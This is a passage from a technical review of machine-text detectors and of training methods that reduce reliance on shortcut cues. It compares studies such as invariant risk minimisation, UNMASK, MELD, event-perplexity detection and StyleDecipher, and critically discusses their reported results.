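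The main experiment by Russell and colleagues supports both observations. Five people who often use language models for writing read 300 non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Without training or feedback, the readers mislabelled only one article by majority vote, a machine text. In one batch of 60 articles, the machine half had been paraphrased. The readers labelled the whole batch correctly, and Pangram and GPTZero detected all 30 machine texts. Binoculars detected only 60% of them and Fast-DetectGPT only 57%, though both had detected every unparaphrased article by the same model.

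The readers mentioned vocabulary most often, such as "crucial" or "testament", and predictable sentence patterns second most often. Paraphrasing made the vocabulary more noticeable. Readers mentioned it in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for unparaphrased articles by the same model. The paraphrase had apparently replaced some machine wording with other machine wording. In one case, the replacement words also included "crucial" 60% of the time.

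Other clues were closer to content. About a quarter of the explanations mentioned originality, and 22% mentioned quotations, for instance because every expert in an article sounded the same. The readers may therefore have had evidence that rewording doesn't remove.

The vote produced no false positives on 150 human articles. With so few articles, the true rate could still be as high as 2%, and it may differ for human writing other than professionally edited journalism. Four other people, who rarely or never used language models for writing, flagged about half of the human articles they read as machine-written. They tended to treat a neutral tone or an unusual word as a sign of machine writing.

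Even the experienced readers could be misled by a shortcut. One of them recognised at least 87% of the machine texts in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of the disguised ones. That reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The other four readers relied on different clues and outvoted this one.

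## Training objectives that penalise unstable cues

Developers can add reworded texts to the training data only if they know which cues to change. They can instead change the loss so that a cue counts for less when its link to the label varies. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from general text classification, such as sorting news by topic, rather than from detectors.

### Invariant risk minimisation

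Ordinary training pools all the texts and minimises the average loss, so it cannot distinguish a cue that works equally well everywhere from one that works well in some sources and badly in others. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) keeps the sources apart. Developers split the training data into *environments*, such as forum posts and newspaper articles, each with its own human and machine texts. Training then looks for a representation of the texts for which one and the same classifier is the best in every environment:

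min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

Here Φ turns a text into a list of numbers (its representation), w turns those numbers into a prediction, w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w, and Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e.

Solving this directly is too hard, because every candidate Φ would require a search for the best classifier in each environment. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore use a common approximation, IRMv1. Φ now outputs the final score itself, and w is a single number that multiplies the score and always equals 1:

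min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (dRᵉ(w × Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

If the derivative is zero, the scores already have the best size for environment e. Otherwise, larger or smaller scores would lower the loss there. The objective adds the square of the derivative to the loss as a penalty, weighted by λ.

Suppose a detector is trained on two environments of equal size and can use two cues. Slang predicts the label 90% of the time in environment A and 60% in environment B. The other cue is right 75% of the time in both. In the pooled data slang is also right 75% of the time, so ordinary training gives both cues the same weight, ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. But the best weight for slang is 2.20 in A and 0.41 in B, while the best weight for the other cue is 1.10 in both.

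| Cues used, each with weight 1.10 | Loss in A and B together | Penalty for λ = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang only | 1.12 | 5.43 | 6.56 |
| Other cue only | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Both | 0.93 | 1.96 | 2.88 |

Of these three classifiers, ordinary training would select the one that uses both cues, while IRM would select the one that does not use slang. If slang later predicts the label only 10% of the time, the classifier that uses both cues is right 42.5% of the time, assuming it guesses at random when the cues disagree. The one that does not use slang is still right 75% of the time.

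If slang predicted the label correctly 75% of the time in both environments, its penalty would be zero too. Developers who use IRM do not have to name the shortcut, but they do need to split the data into environments where its strength differs.

### Three ways a shortcut can arise

Grunenwald and colleagues created shortcuts in three ways, each with two training environments and a test set in which the shortcut was reversed. They mention dialect markers as an example of a shortcut but did not test them.

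In the simplest case, the label causes the cue. The researchers inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words throughout each text, and the inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Openings like "Here is" get into detection data the same way, because they appear only if a chatbot wrote the text.

In confounding, a hidden factor influences both the label and the cue. Here the factor was a random variable that changed some of the labels, and the inserted word tracked it with an error rate of 1% or 10%. In the PAN corpus, genre is such a factor because it affects both the share of machine texts and the amount of past-tense narration.

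Selection bias comes from which texts end up in the collection. For film plots, 70% or 90% of the training texts were long romances or short thrillers, and the test set had only short romances and long thrillers.

The table gives accuracy on the reversed test sets, first for ordinary training and then for IRM. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film is a thriller or a romance.

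| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

The confounding results are doubtful because the paper's claim that IRM was consistently better conflicts with the runs that the researchers used to choose λ. In those runs, ordinary training did better than IRM under confounding for every dataset, label-noise level and λ. On news topics with 20% wrong labels, for instance, ordinary training scored 81.4%, compared with 77.0% for IRM with λ = 100.

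The researchers also chose λ by accuracy on texts with the shortcut reversed, and developers usually do not have such texts. Ordinary held-out texts cannot replace them, because standard training always scored higher on ordinary texts.

### Small differences and wrong labels

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needed only two environments to reduce reliance on the shortcut, provided the shortcut was stronger in one than in the other. Even a small difference in its strength helped, and larger differences tended to help more. When the shortcut was equally strong in both, IRM worked like ordinary training.

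IRM was most useful when the intended cue was weak. The researchers weakened it by giving some texts a wrong label before inserting the words, so the words still matched the labels as often as before. As the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 25%, accuracy on news topics fell from 80.7% to 30.9% with ordinary training but rose from 73.3% to 80.5% with IRM. Ordinary training was better when all the labels were correct because the topic was then easy enough to recognise. A detector that had to use content instead of slang would probably be closer to the case with wrong labels.

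### Cues that carry meaning

Real shortcuts often have some connection to the task, unlike the word "moon", which has nothing to do with whether a book review is helpful. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore also used the film reviews with planted actors' names. Freeman's name again indicated a positive review and Sandler's a negative one, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table shows how many points accuracy fell when the name was misleading.

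| Training | Overall accuracy | Loss on negative reviews naming Freeman | Loss on positive reviews naming Sandler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

With λ = 100, the average loss is only 4.9 points, but this figure is misleading because Freeman's name still did considerable harm, while Sandler's name now made positive reviews easier to recognise. The two names probably had different associations in the pretrained network, so the same penalty was too weak for one and too strong for the other. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that developers have to adjust the penalty carefully for meaningful cues and should check each class separately.

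In another experiment, the classifier had to infer people's professions from short biographies, with gender as the shortcut. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy on the reversed test from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing. If human and machine texts on the same topic differ as little in content as these biographies do, a penalty on style cannot make a content-based detector accurate.

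### What IRM would require of a detector

Each environment would need the same proportion of human and machine texts. Otherwise the best classifier changes between environments even when the cues are stable. Splitting PAN by genre would cause this problem unless developers first equalised that proportion across genres.

The penalty can also vanish when a network relies entirely on slang. For the logistic loss, the derivative in the formula is the average of (p − y) × z, where z is a text's score and p − y is the classifier's error. If the network labels all its training texts correctly and with great confidence, the errors are close to zero, and so is the penalty. Detectors often fit their training texts almost this well. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained network, which makes a perfect fit less likely. They warn that IRM may work differently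 when developers train the whole network, as they usually do for detectors.

Natural environments may not differ in the way that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, earlier research that used the genres of MultiNLI as environments found little benefit. IRM did better when researchers built the environments around a known bias.

### Shortcuts as small programs

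UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for the shortcuts instead of relying on a split of the data:

1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each one as an expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text, such as whether it contains "never".
2. A program evaluates the expressions on the training texts and keeps those that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
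3. The researchers check whether the classifier predicts that label too often for texts that contain the pattern but have a different label.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some texts, as in the test of the MultiNLI cues, and a second model checks that the correct label has stayed the same.

The edits are mostly reliable. In a check of 100 accepted ones, 94 had preserved the correct label.

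The researchers then use the same expressions to correct the classifier. They group the training texts by label and by whether the pattern is present, and take the same number from each group. For toxic comments, retraining only BERT's final layer on these balanced groups raised its accuracy on the worst group (a combination of label and identity mentioned) from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in a published result that used hand-labelled groups.

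This retraining did not help BERT on natural language inference. The best method for that task first trained a simple model on the cues alone, then combined its predictions with BERT's during training, so that BERT gained little from learning what the cues already predicted. On HANS, a test in which words shared by the two sentences are a misleading cue, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. A method that works on one task therefore may not work on another.

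UNMASK can find shortcuts without being given a list of them, but only those that can be written as an expression. Ravuru and Srivastava say that it misses biases of topic and style. That seems slightly too pessimistic for detectors, since some features of style, such as "contains a bullet point" and "has no final full stop", are easy to write as expressions. When they ran the first two steps on a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, the patterns they found included length, Markdown headers and apologetic refusals. A formal tone or an even sentence rhythm would be much harder to capture.

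Filling every group also requires some texts that break the link between style and label. If every human text in a corpus contains slang and no machine text does, the groups for human text without slang and machine text with slang are empty, which leaves only two of the four.

### Penalties on large weights

Simpler penalties depend only on the size of the weights. An L1 penalty adds λ Σⱼ |βⱼ| to the loss and an L2 penalty adds λ Σⱼ βⱼ², where βⱼ is the weight of input j. This *regularisation* favours small weights, and some researchers hoped it would also reduce reliance on shortcuts.

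In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found that regularisation often fails to mitigate shortcuts. They distinguish known concepts, which experts have identified as relevant to the label, from unknown concepts, which are relevant but unidentified. Their L1 and L2 penalties apply to everything except the known concepts.

In simulations with a linear model, all the penalties worked when the shortcut overlapped only with known concepts. When it also overlapped with unknown concepts, or was a noisy copy of the label, L1, L2 and a combination of the two failed. A penalty cannot distinguish a shortcut from a relevant but unknown concept. For a detector, most of the relevant content cues are unknown, so overlap with unknown concepts is the more realistic case.

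The paper also offers a proof that an L2 penalty cannot increase a shortcut's weight, but in its own simulation L2 made the model depend on the shortcut more. To see how this can happen, suppose the output equals one genuine cue, a shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with that cue, and both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the genuine cue gets a weight of 1 and the shortcut 0. With an L2 penalty of λ = 0.5 on the squared-error loss, the weights become 0.53 and 0.25. Because L2 squares the weights, one large weight incurs a larger penalty than two moderate ones, so training moves some of the weight to the shortcut.

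Another method, causal effect regularisation, penalises each input in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the label. It worked in all the simulations, but the researchers had supplied the effects themselves, setting the shortcut's to 0.001 and every other input's to 1. Developers who know the effects that well could delete the shortcut instead.

On MultiNLI, with negation words as the shortcut, penalties above 0.01 reduced reliance on the shortcut but also made predictions worse. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut overlapped only with known concepts. Hong and colleagues suggest using simpler models, but that is little help to developers who need a large pretrained network to recognise subtle differences in content.

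### Mixing texts that follow and break the rule

Korakakis and colleagues use a small network to find exceptions to the shortcut. They train it in the ordinary way and assume that the texts it gets wrong are mostly those for which the shortcut fails. The main network then trains on mixtures. For each text xᵢ that the small network got right, the method randomly picks a text xⱼ with the same label that it got wrong, and computes

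zᵢ = (1 − λ) f(xᵢ) + λ f(xⱼ)

where f(x) is the network's representation of a text and λ is now a random number between 0 and 0.5. The label stays the same. In a detector, a human text with slang would mix with one without it, which makes slang a less distinct cue for "human".

BERT's average accuracy on three outside tests rose from 50.7% to 67.1%, while its in-distribution accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The next best method scored 63.2%, even though it was given information about which texts followed the shortcut.

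Developers can use this method without knowing the shortcut, but the small network has to make enough mistakes. In their experiment with toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava had to leave out a related method, which gives misclassified texts more weight, because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the comments. Many detectors make even fewer mistakes on familiar texts.

A classifier can also stop relying on a shortcut that its representations still contain. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily another model could recover shared words, a typical shortcut in natural language inference, from the representations. The score was 2.9 after ordinary training, 2.7 after their own method (a difference within the margin of error) and as high as 4.5 after other methods.

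### Deleting a direction from the representation

A more direct method is to delete the shortcut from the representation. A cue such as negation may correspond to a direction in the space of representations. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction and h is the representation of a text, then

h′ = h − (v · h) v

is the same representation without its component along v. A linear classifier that receives h′ cannot use that component. To find v, developers need texts with and without the cue, so they have to know what they want to remove.

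Ravuru and Srivastava tried LEACE, a method of this kind, with the cues that UNMASK had confirmed. On toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 65.4% for BERT and from 55.7% to 64.6% for RoBERTa. Both gains were smaller than those from retraining the final layer. On inference pairs from SNLI, which neither network had seen in training, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6% for BERT and from 84.3% to 82.3% for RoBERTa. Deleting the directions apparently removed information that BERT needed for the task.

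These were general classifiers, and the risk may be greater for a detector. If its human training texts are sloppy and its machine texts tidy, the direction for slang may be almost the same as the direction for "human". Deleting the slang direction would then leave the detector with little information for distinguishing human from machine text.

### A detector with a test for each model family

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, changed the training objective of an actual detector. An ordinary detector treats all language models as one class, so it can reach a low average loss even if it does badly on a rare model. MELD sorts 78 generators into seven families, such as GPT and Llama, and learns to distinguish each family from human text. Its loss is

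L = (1/7) Σ_g L_g + 0.15 L_task + 0.15 L_family + 0.10 L_format

where L_g is the loss for distinguishing family g from human text. L_task concerns what the model did, such as generating or paraphrasing, and L_family concerns which family it belongs to. L_format penalises a difference in score between two versions of the same text with different formatting. It is the only term that directly penalises an unstable cue, and developers have to choose the formats in advance.

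MELD also represents human writing with eight reference points instead of one, and compares each token with the nearest. A forum post and a scientific abstract can therefore both look human without resembling each other.

Giving all model families equal weight should reduce reliance on cues that identify only the most common models. It cannot prevent reliance on slang, because the human texts are the same in all seven comparisons and slang would be an equally good cue in each. The training data have to guard against that instead, and they include nearly 1.5 million scientific passages, each paired with a machine rewrite.

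The table compares the AUROC of MELD and ModernBERT-Detect, another trained detector, on texts from outside MELD's training data. The last row gives results on a new test set with text from four recent chat models.

| Test set | MELD | ModernBERT-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.991 | 0.979 |
| M4GT | 0.775 | 0.769 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| DetectRL | 0.998 | 0.879 |
| MELD-eval | 0.999 | 0.997 |

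MELD does better on every set, but on M4GT the difference is within the margin of error, and both detectors do much worse there than on the other sets. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because MELD has about a billion parameters and was trained on a mixture of 10.3 million texts.

MELD detected 98% of the text from two DeepSeek models at a false-positive rate of 1%, although its training data included no text from that model family. The source passages and rewriting procedure were the same as for a model whose text it had trained on, so this tests transfer to a new generator but not to a new kind of writing.

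Finding a threshold remains difficult. Li and colleagues set a new threshold for each test set, using the human texts in that set. With the threshold stored for a 1% false-positive rate, the actual rate was 1.6% on validation texts and 5.5% on those with 192 words or fewer.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of formatting by giving four detectors 400 human passages and their machine rewrites in eight formats, including lists, tables and chat layouts. In the worst format, ModernBERT-Detect flagged 7.7% of the human passages as machine-written and MELD flagged 1.8%. When a program removed the formatting first, all four detectors, including two older ones based on RoBERTa, flagged between 0.8% and 1.0%. For layout cues that developers can list in advance, cleaning the input therefore worked at least as well as training the detector to ignore them.

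## Detection from content instead of style

The methods in the last two sections weaken style cues in the hope that a detector will use something better. It is hard to say what that could be, because a person and a language model can write the same sentence, so meaning alone may not determine the label.

### Two views of style

Write c for a text's content and s for its style. The logarithm of Smirnov's ratio, which compares how likely machines and people are to write a given text, then splits into two parts:

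log [p(c, s | machine) / p(c, s | human)] = log [p(c | machine) / p(c | human)] + log [p(s | c, machine) / p(s | c, human)]

The first part compares how often models and people express this content, and the second compares how often they would word it this way. A detector that ignores style can use only the first part. If models and people complain about cold soup equally often, that part is zero and the detector does no better than chance on those complaints.

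Style can be considered a shortcut because it can change without changing who thought of the content. A school mostly wants to know whether the student did the thinking. Geng and Poibeau point out that writers sometimes use a language model only to help with language and do the substantive work themselves.

Style is arguably the real signal, because the label depends on who produced the words. If a model writes an essay from a student's detailed notes, it supplies only the wording, so a detector based on content would have nothing to use. Huang and colleagues' detectors apparently relied on style. Geng and Poibeau also cite studies in which a classifier could tell language models apart by their distinct styles.

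Both arguments can be right if only the unstable parts of style count as shortcuts. A habit of wording is fair evidence if it holds across sources and remains after paraphrasing. The same test applies to content, such as Adam Sandler's name in the film reviews. But even stable habits may not stay reliable. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap between human and machine text to narrow as people pick up habits from the models they use.

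### A text as a sequence of events

Tian, Pan and Peng (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Long-Form Content with Latent-Space Variables*, tried to detect machine text mainly from the events it describes. Their method has three steps:

1. An extraction program finds the *trigger* of each event, which is the word that signals it most clearly, such as "quit" in a sentence about an executive leaving a company. Another program reduces each trigger to its dictionary form.
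2. A small transformer learns from human texts alone which triggers tend to follow which.
3. For a new text, the transformer's probabilities give an event perplexity, which is ordinary perplexity with triggers in place of tokens.

Here a high value suggests machine text, because the transformer was trained only on human sequences. It therefore cannot learn the quirks of a particular generator, though it can still learn those of its human sources.

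Tian and colleagues expected events to help detect machine text for two reasons. First, earlier research had found that long machine texts are fluent from sentence to sentence but less coherent in how topics and events follow one another. Training a model to predict the next token rewards local fluency more than a sensible overall plot. Second, rewording a text replaces tokens but should leave the events unchanged.

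They tested the method on film synopses from Wikipedia, news articles and introductions to scientific papers. GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote counterparts from details such as a reworded title and first sentence. The models wrote some texts directly, some from their own outline, and some with an outline and a round of revision. The researchers then made two more versions of the revised texts, paraphrasing 40% of the sentences in one and replacing about 15% of the words with synonyms in the other. The table gives the AUROC on all these machine texts together.

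| Detector | Film synopses | News | Scientific introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.642 | 0.565 | 0.653 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.646 | 0.750 | 0.734 |
| Event perplexity | 0.976 | 0.912 | 0.759 |
| Fast-DetectGPT and events combined | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.855 |

Tian and colleagues advertise a 31% improvement over Fast-DetectGPT, a figure that matches the average improvement from the combined method. Events alone improve the average by 24% but hardly help on scientific introductions. The researchers suggest that scientific writing depends less on events and that their event extraction was less reliable there.

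Event perplexity also did worse than Fast-DetectGPT on the plainest machine text, which the models wrote directly and with a setting that favours likely words. On news, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 and event perplexity had 0.80. On scientific introductions, the figures were 0.99 and 0.61.

Asking the models to plan made their events easier to distinguish from human ones. On news written with the ordinary setting, the AUROC of event perplexity rose from 0.83 without an outline to 0.95 with one, and to 0.97 after revision. Detection was harder on short texts. At 128 tokens, which contain about 16 triggers, the AUROC was still 0.83 for film synopses but only 0.55 for scientific introductions.

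### How much of an event is wording

A trigger is still a word, so it carries some style. The sloppy noodle review has the triggers "go", "wait", "come" and "go", and the tidy one has "visit", "wait", "arrive" and "return". Both reviews describe the same four events, but they share only the trigger "wait".

Tian and colleagues also tried event *types*, a fixed set of 168 categories. Synonyms should usually fall into the same category, so types are closer to content than triggers are. The next table compares the AUROC of the same kind of sequence model on different inputs.

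| Input | Film synopses | News | Scientific introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classes, such as noun or verb | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Verbs | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Event types | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Triggers in random order | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Triggers in their original order | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Triggers work better than types in every case, especially on film synopses and news. Tian and colleagues think types are too general to capture finer differences in meaning. That is plausible, but triggers also preserve word choice, such as "quit" instead of "resign", so their advantage could come from style. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

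For film synopses, the order of the triggers adds very little, so the detector needs little more than the set of event words. Pu and colleagues found a similar result when they shuffled the tokens of machine-written stories. For news, the order adds 0.11, the paper's best evidence that models arrange events differently from people.

The rewording results also suggest that event perplexity depends partly on wording. On scientific introductions, its AUROC was 0.78 on the revised texts, 0.88 after paraphrasing and 0.90 after synonym substitution. If it depended only on the events in a text, rewording should have made little difference. The researchers chose the synonyms to which GPT-2 XL assigned the lowest probability, which probably introduced rarer triggers. They reworded only the machine texts, so it is unclear whether a reworded human text would also look machine-written.

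Even a real difference in events may come from the task. The human synopses retell existing films and the reporters describe real events, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 had to make up most of the story. Giving a model the facts and asking only for the prose would remove much of that difference. The AUROC of 0.73 to 0.85 for event types is therefore a sign that content can help, but it doesn't measure how much content would help when a model writes from detailed notes. Both models are also old, and newer ones may handle plots better.

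### The same idea with verbs

Creanga and Dinu, whose RoBERTa detector flagged so many formal texts, used the event-based approach as a control on M4. They replaced the extraction program with spaCy, a language-processing program, and treated every verb as an event. The AUROC was 0.577 on WikiHow, 0.459 on Reddit, 0.413 on Wikipedia, 0.393 on peer reviews and 0.385 on arXiv abstracts. On the last four sources, the event-based detector tended to rate machine texts as more human than the human texts.

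They also measured how many verbs stay the same when Mistral rewords a text. They divided the number of distinct verbs that appear in both versions by the number that appear in either, and got 0.067. In one example, Mistral changed "analyze" and "discover" to "examine" and "reveal". They conclude that events are more like wording choices than stable properties of content.

That conclusion is fair for verbs but less convincing for events, because examining something and analysing it can be the same event. The two noodle reviews would score zero on this measure, because a verb extractor would miss "wait", which is a noun in the tidy version.

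Length also explains part of the drop. Creanga and Dinu report an average of about 38 different verbs in a machine text and about 17 in a reworded one. At those averages, even if all 17 came from the original, the score could be no higher than 17/38, or 0.45. The paper is also not quite consistent, since its claim that rewording changed 87% of the event sequences fits another score it reports, 13.1%, rather than 0.067.

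Creanga and Dinu acknowledge that a full event extractor might behave differently, so their control does not refute the original method. But the switch to verbs cannot be the whole explanation, because verbs had an AUROC of 0.78 on Tian and colleagues' scientific introductions. The machine texts on M4 also came mostly from Bloomz instead of GPT-4 and Llama 3, and abstracts are much shorter than introductions. The paper gives no details of how the researchers trained the sequence model, which may matter just as much. A proper replication would run the original extractor on M4 and compare triggers, types and verbs on the same texts.

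The control did expose a practical weakness in detection from content, which depends on how well software can extract that content. When Creanga and Dinu swapped 30% of the characters for lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", about 70% of the extracted verbs changed, although a reader would notice no change in style or content. The extraction program rarely failed outright, so the user would usually get no warning.

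### How far style alone goes

*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) includes a style baseline simple enough to inspect. The baseline is a logistic regression on counts of fixed patterns in a text, including dashes, curly quotation marks, bold type, connectives such as "Moreover", casual words such as "kinda", and polished ones such as "utilizing".

This baseline had an AUROC of 76 to 82 out of 100 on MIRAGE, a benchmark of text that models generated, polished or rewrote, and 88 to 91 on DetectRL. The full system passes a text through a language model, averages the internal representations at each layer, and measures how far these averages lie along a direction that separates machine text from human text. It scored 94 to 99 on MIRAGE and almost 100 on DetectRL.

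All these scores come from in-distribution tests. Some of the baseline's patterns match refusals, chatbot labels and template phrases rather than style. Dingfelder and Riess found many stock openings in DetectRL, so these patterns may explain part of the baseline's higher score there.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva attribute the gap between the baseline and the full system to information in the representations that their patterns miss. An average over a whole text's representations contains information about its topic and claims, but the patterns could also be missing subtler style, so the gap does not measure content.

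They also checked which words lie closest to each end of the learned directions, using four language models. "Utilizing" and "endeavors" were at the machine end in all four, while "anyway" and "basically" tended to be at the human end. This looks like a fairly general difference in tone. But in some models the human end also had British spellings such as "programme" and "analysed", and the machine end had American ones such as "color" and "favorable", probably because some of DetectRL's human texts are BBC articles. An American who writes "color" would then look slightly more like a machine, so the same direction can mix a plausible sign of machine text with a shortcut.

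Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDecipher*, use style deliberately. Their premise is that a language model changes human writing more than machine writing when it rewrites a text. They have GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite each text and then compare the two versions in three ways:

- how many word sequences the versions share
- how many edits turn one version into the other
- how similar a BERT-based model's representations of the two versions are

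A set of decision trees then turns these measurements into a label. A model asked to rewrite the sloppy noodle review would probably change nearly every phrase, but it might leave much of the tidy one unchanged.

The AUROC was 0.936 on news, 0.946 on student essays, 0.872 on Yelp reviews and 0.811 on program code. The average of about 0.89 was the highest of all the detectors tested, but only 0.02 above the average for RAIDAR, an earlier detector that also measures how much a rewrite changes a text. Another detector, R-Detect, scored higher on news, at 0.982.

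The news result is encouraging because the human articles came from Reuters, where editors had presumably corrected them, so the method must use more than the contrast between sloppy and tidy writing. However, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the machine texts in this comparison as well as doing the rewriting. It may leave its own phrasing alone, and text from an unrelated model might change as much as human text does. In Creanga and Dinu's test of RAIDAR's approach, T5 rewrote texts from M4 and the AUROC was 0.492, no better than guessing. The formula for shared word sequences also counts them without dividing by the text's length, so length can become a cue again.

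### When content decides the label

Misinformation detection is a useful comparison because the label depends on content. "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki" is false in any style. Sentiment, tone and word choice are therefore shortcuts, even when they predict the label.

In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested seven misinformation detectors on 14 existing collections and two new ones. They distinguished shortcuts that already exist in a collection from those that a language model adds. Among the existing shortcuts, they examined sentiment, style, topic and perplexity. They picked training texts in which, for example, most false items were negative and most true ones positive, then reversed the pattern in the test texts.

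On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, a DeBERTa-based detector's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% when sentiment was the shortcut. These percentages match 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29, so the test set may have been small and the exact size of the drop is uncertain. On some other collections, accuracy stayed the same or rose.

Llama 3 added the shortcuts by rewriting the texts. It changed the wording in a general way, gave the texts a particular sentiment, tone or level of vocabulary, or imitated writers of a certain age or gender. The link between these changes and the label again differed between training and test. The next table shows the average accuracy over all 16 collections. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%.

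| Added shortcut | Detector built on BERT | Detector built on DeBERTa | Llama 3, prompted without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 11.2% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 52.6% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 56.4% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 6.4% | 56.9% |
| Writer's age | 73.4% | 74.6% | 53.8% |
| Writer's gender | 74.3% | 74.0% | 53.6% |

An accuracy of 7% is far worse than guessing and means the detector followed the word choice almost every time. Three detectors designed to resist bias did little better. Detectors trained on the texts with added sentiment also became better at classifying sentiment in two unrelated datasets, by up to 26.7%, without being trained to do so.

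Rewriting texts to imitate an age or gender did little harm, mainly because Llama 3 did it badly. Three human judges could hardly tell which age or gender a text was supposed to convey, but they reliably recognised sentiment, tone and word choice. They were 91.2% accurate at judging whether the rewritten texts were true or false, so rewriting had mostly preserved the labels.

Wan and colleagues treat the prompted language models as robust, but the models' accuracy, though almost constant, was never much better than guessing. The models also had no training texts from which to learn the shortcut, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a language model would resist it after training.

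### Rewriting every text before classification

*Truth over Tricks* counters shortcuts by having a language model rewrite every text before training and before each prediction. The model paraphrases the text, summarises it, or gives it a neutral sentiment, tone or vocabulary. For the detector built on BERT, paraphrasing raised accuracy from 7.0% to 63.4% when word choice was the shortcut. When sentiment was the shortcut, accuracy reached 40.0% with summaries but only 14.7% with paraphrases, presumably because a paraphrase keeps the sentiment.

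All of these figures are below the original 78.1%, and 40.0% is still worse than guessing. When the added shortcut was age or gender, rewriting slightly lowered accuracy. A developer who does not know which shortcut the data contain therefore cannot be sure which kind of rewriting to use, or whether to use any. Wan and colleagues tried combining two kinds on only one collection, where it worked better.

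Rewriting the training texts with a language model keeps the evidence that decides the label in misinformation detection. If the task is to detect machine text, the same rewriting would remove any legitimate signal in the human writers' style, because it would replace their wording with the model's. A detector trained on the rewritten texts would have to rely mostly on content.

That makes the method unattractive for a working detector but useful as an experiment. Researchers could have one language model turn matched human and machine texts into plain lists of claims, then train a classifier on the lists. If it did no better than chance, the content of those texts would give that classifier little help in telling them apart. A good score would be harder to interpret. If the premise of *StyleDecipher* is right, the model would keep more of the original wording in machine texts than in human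 ones, and the classifier could use that difference. Replacing the claims with fixed categories, as Tian and colleagues did with event types, would remove more of the wording but also some of the content.
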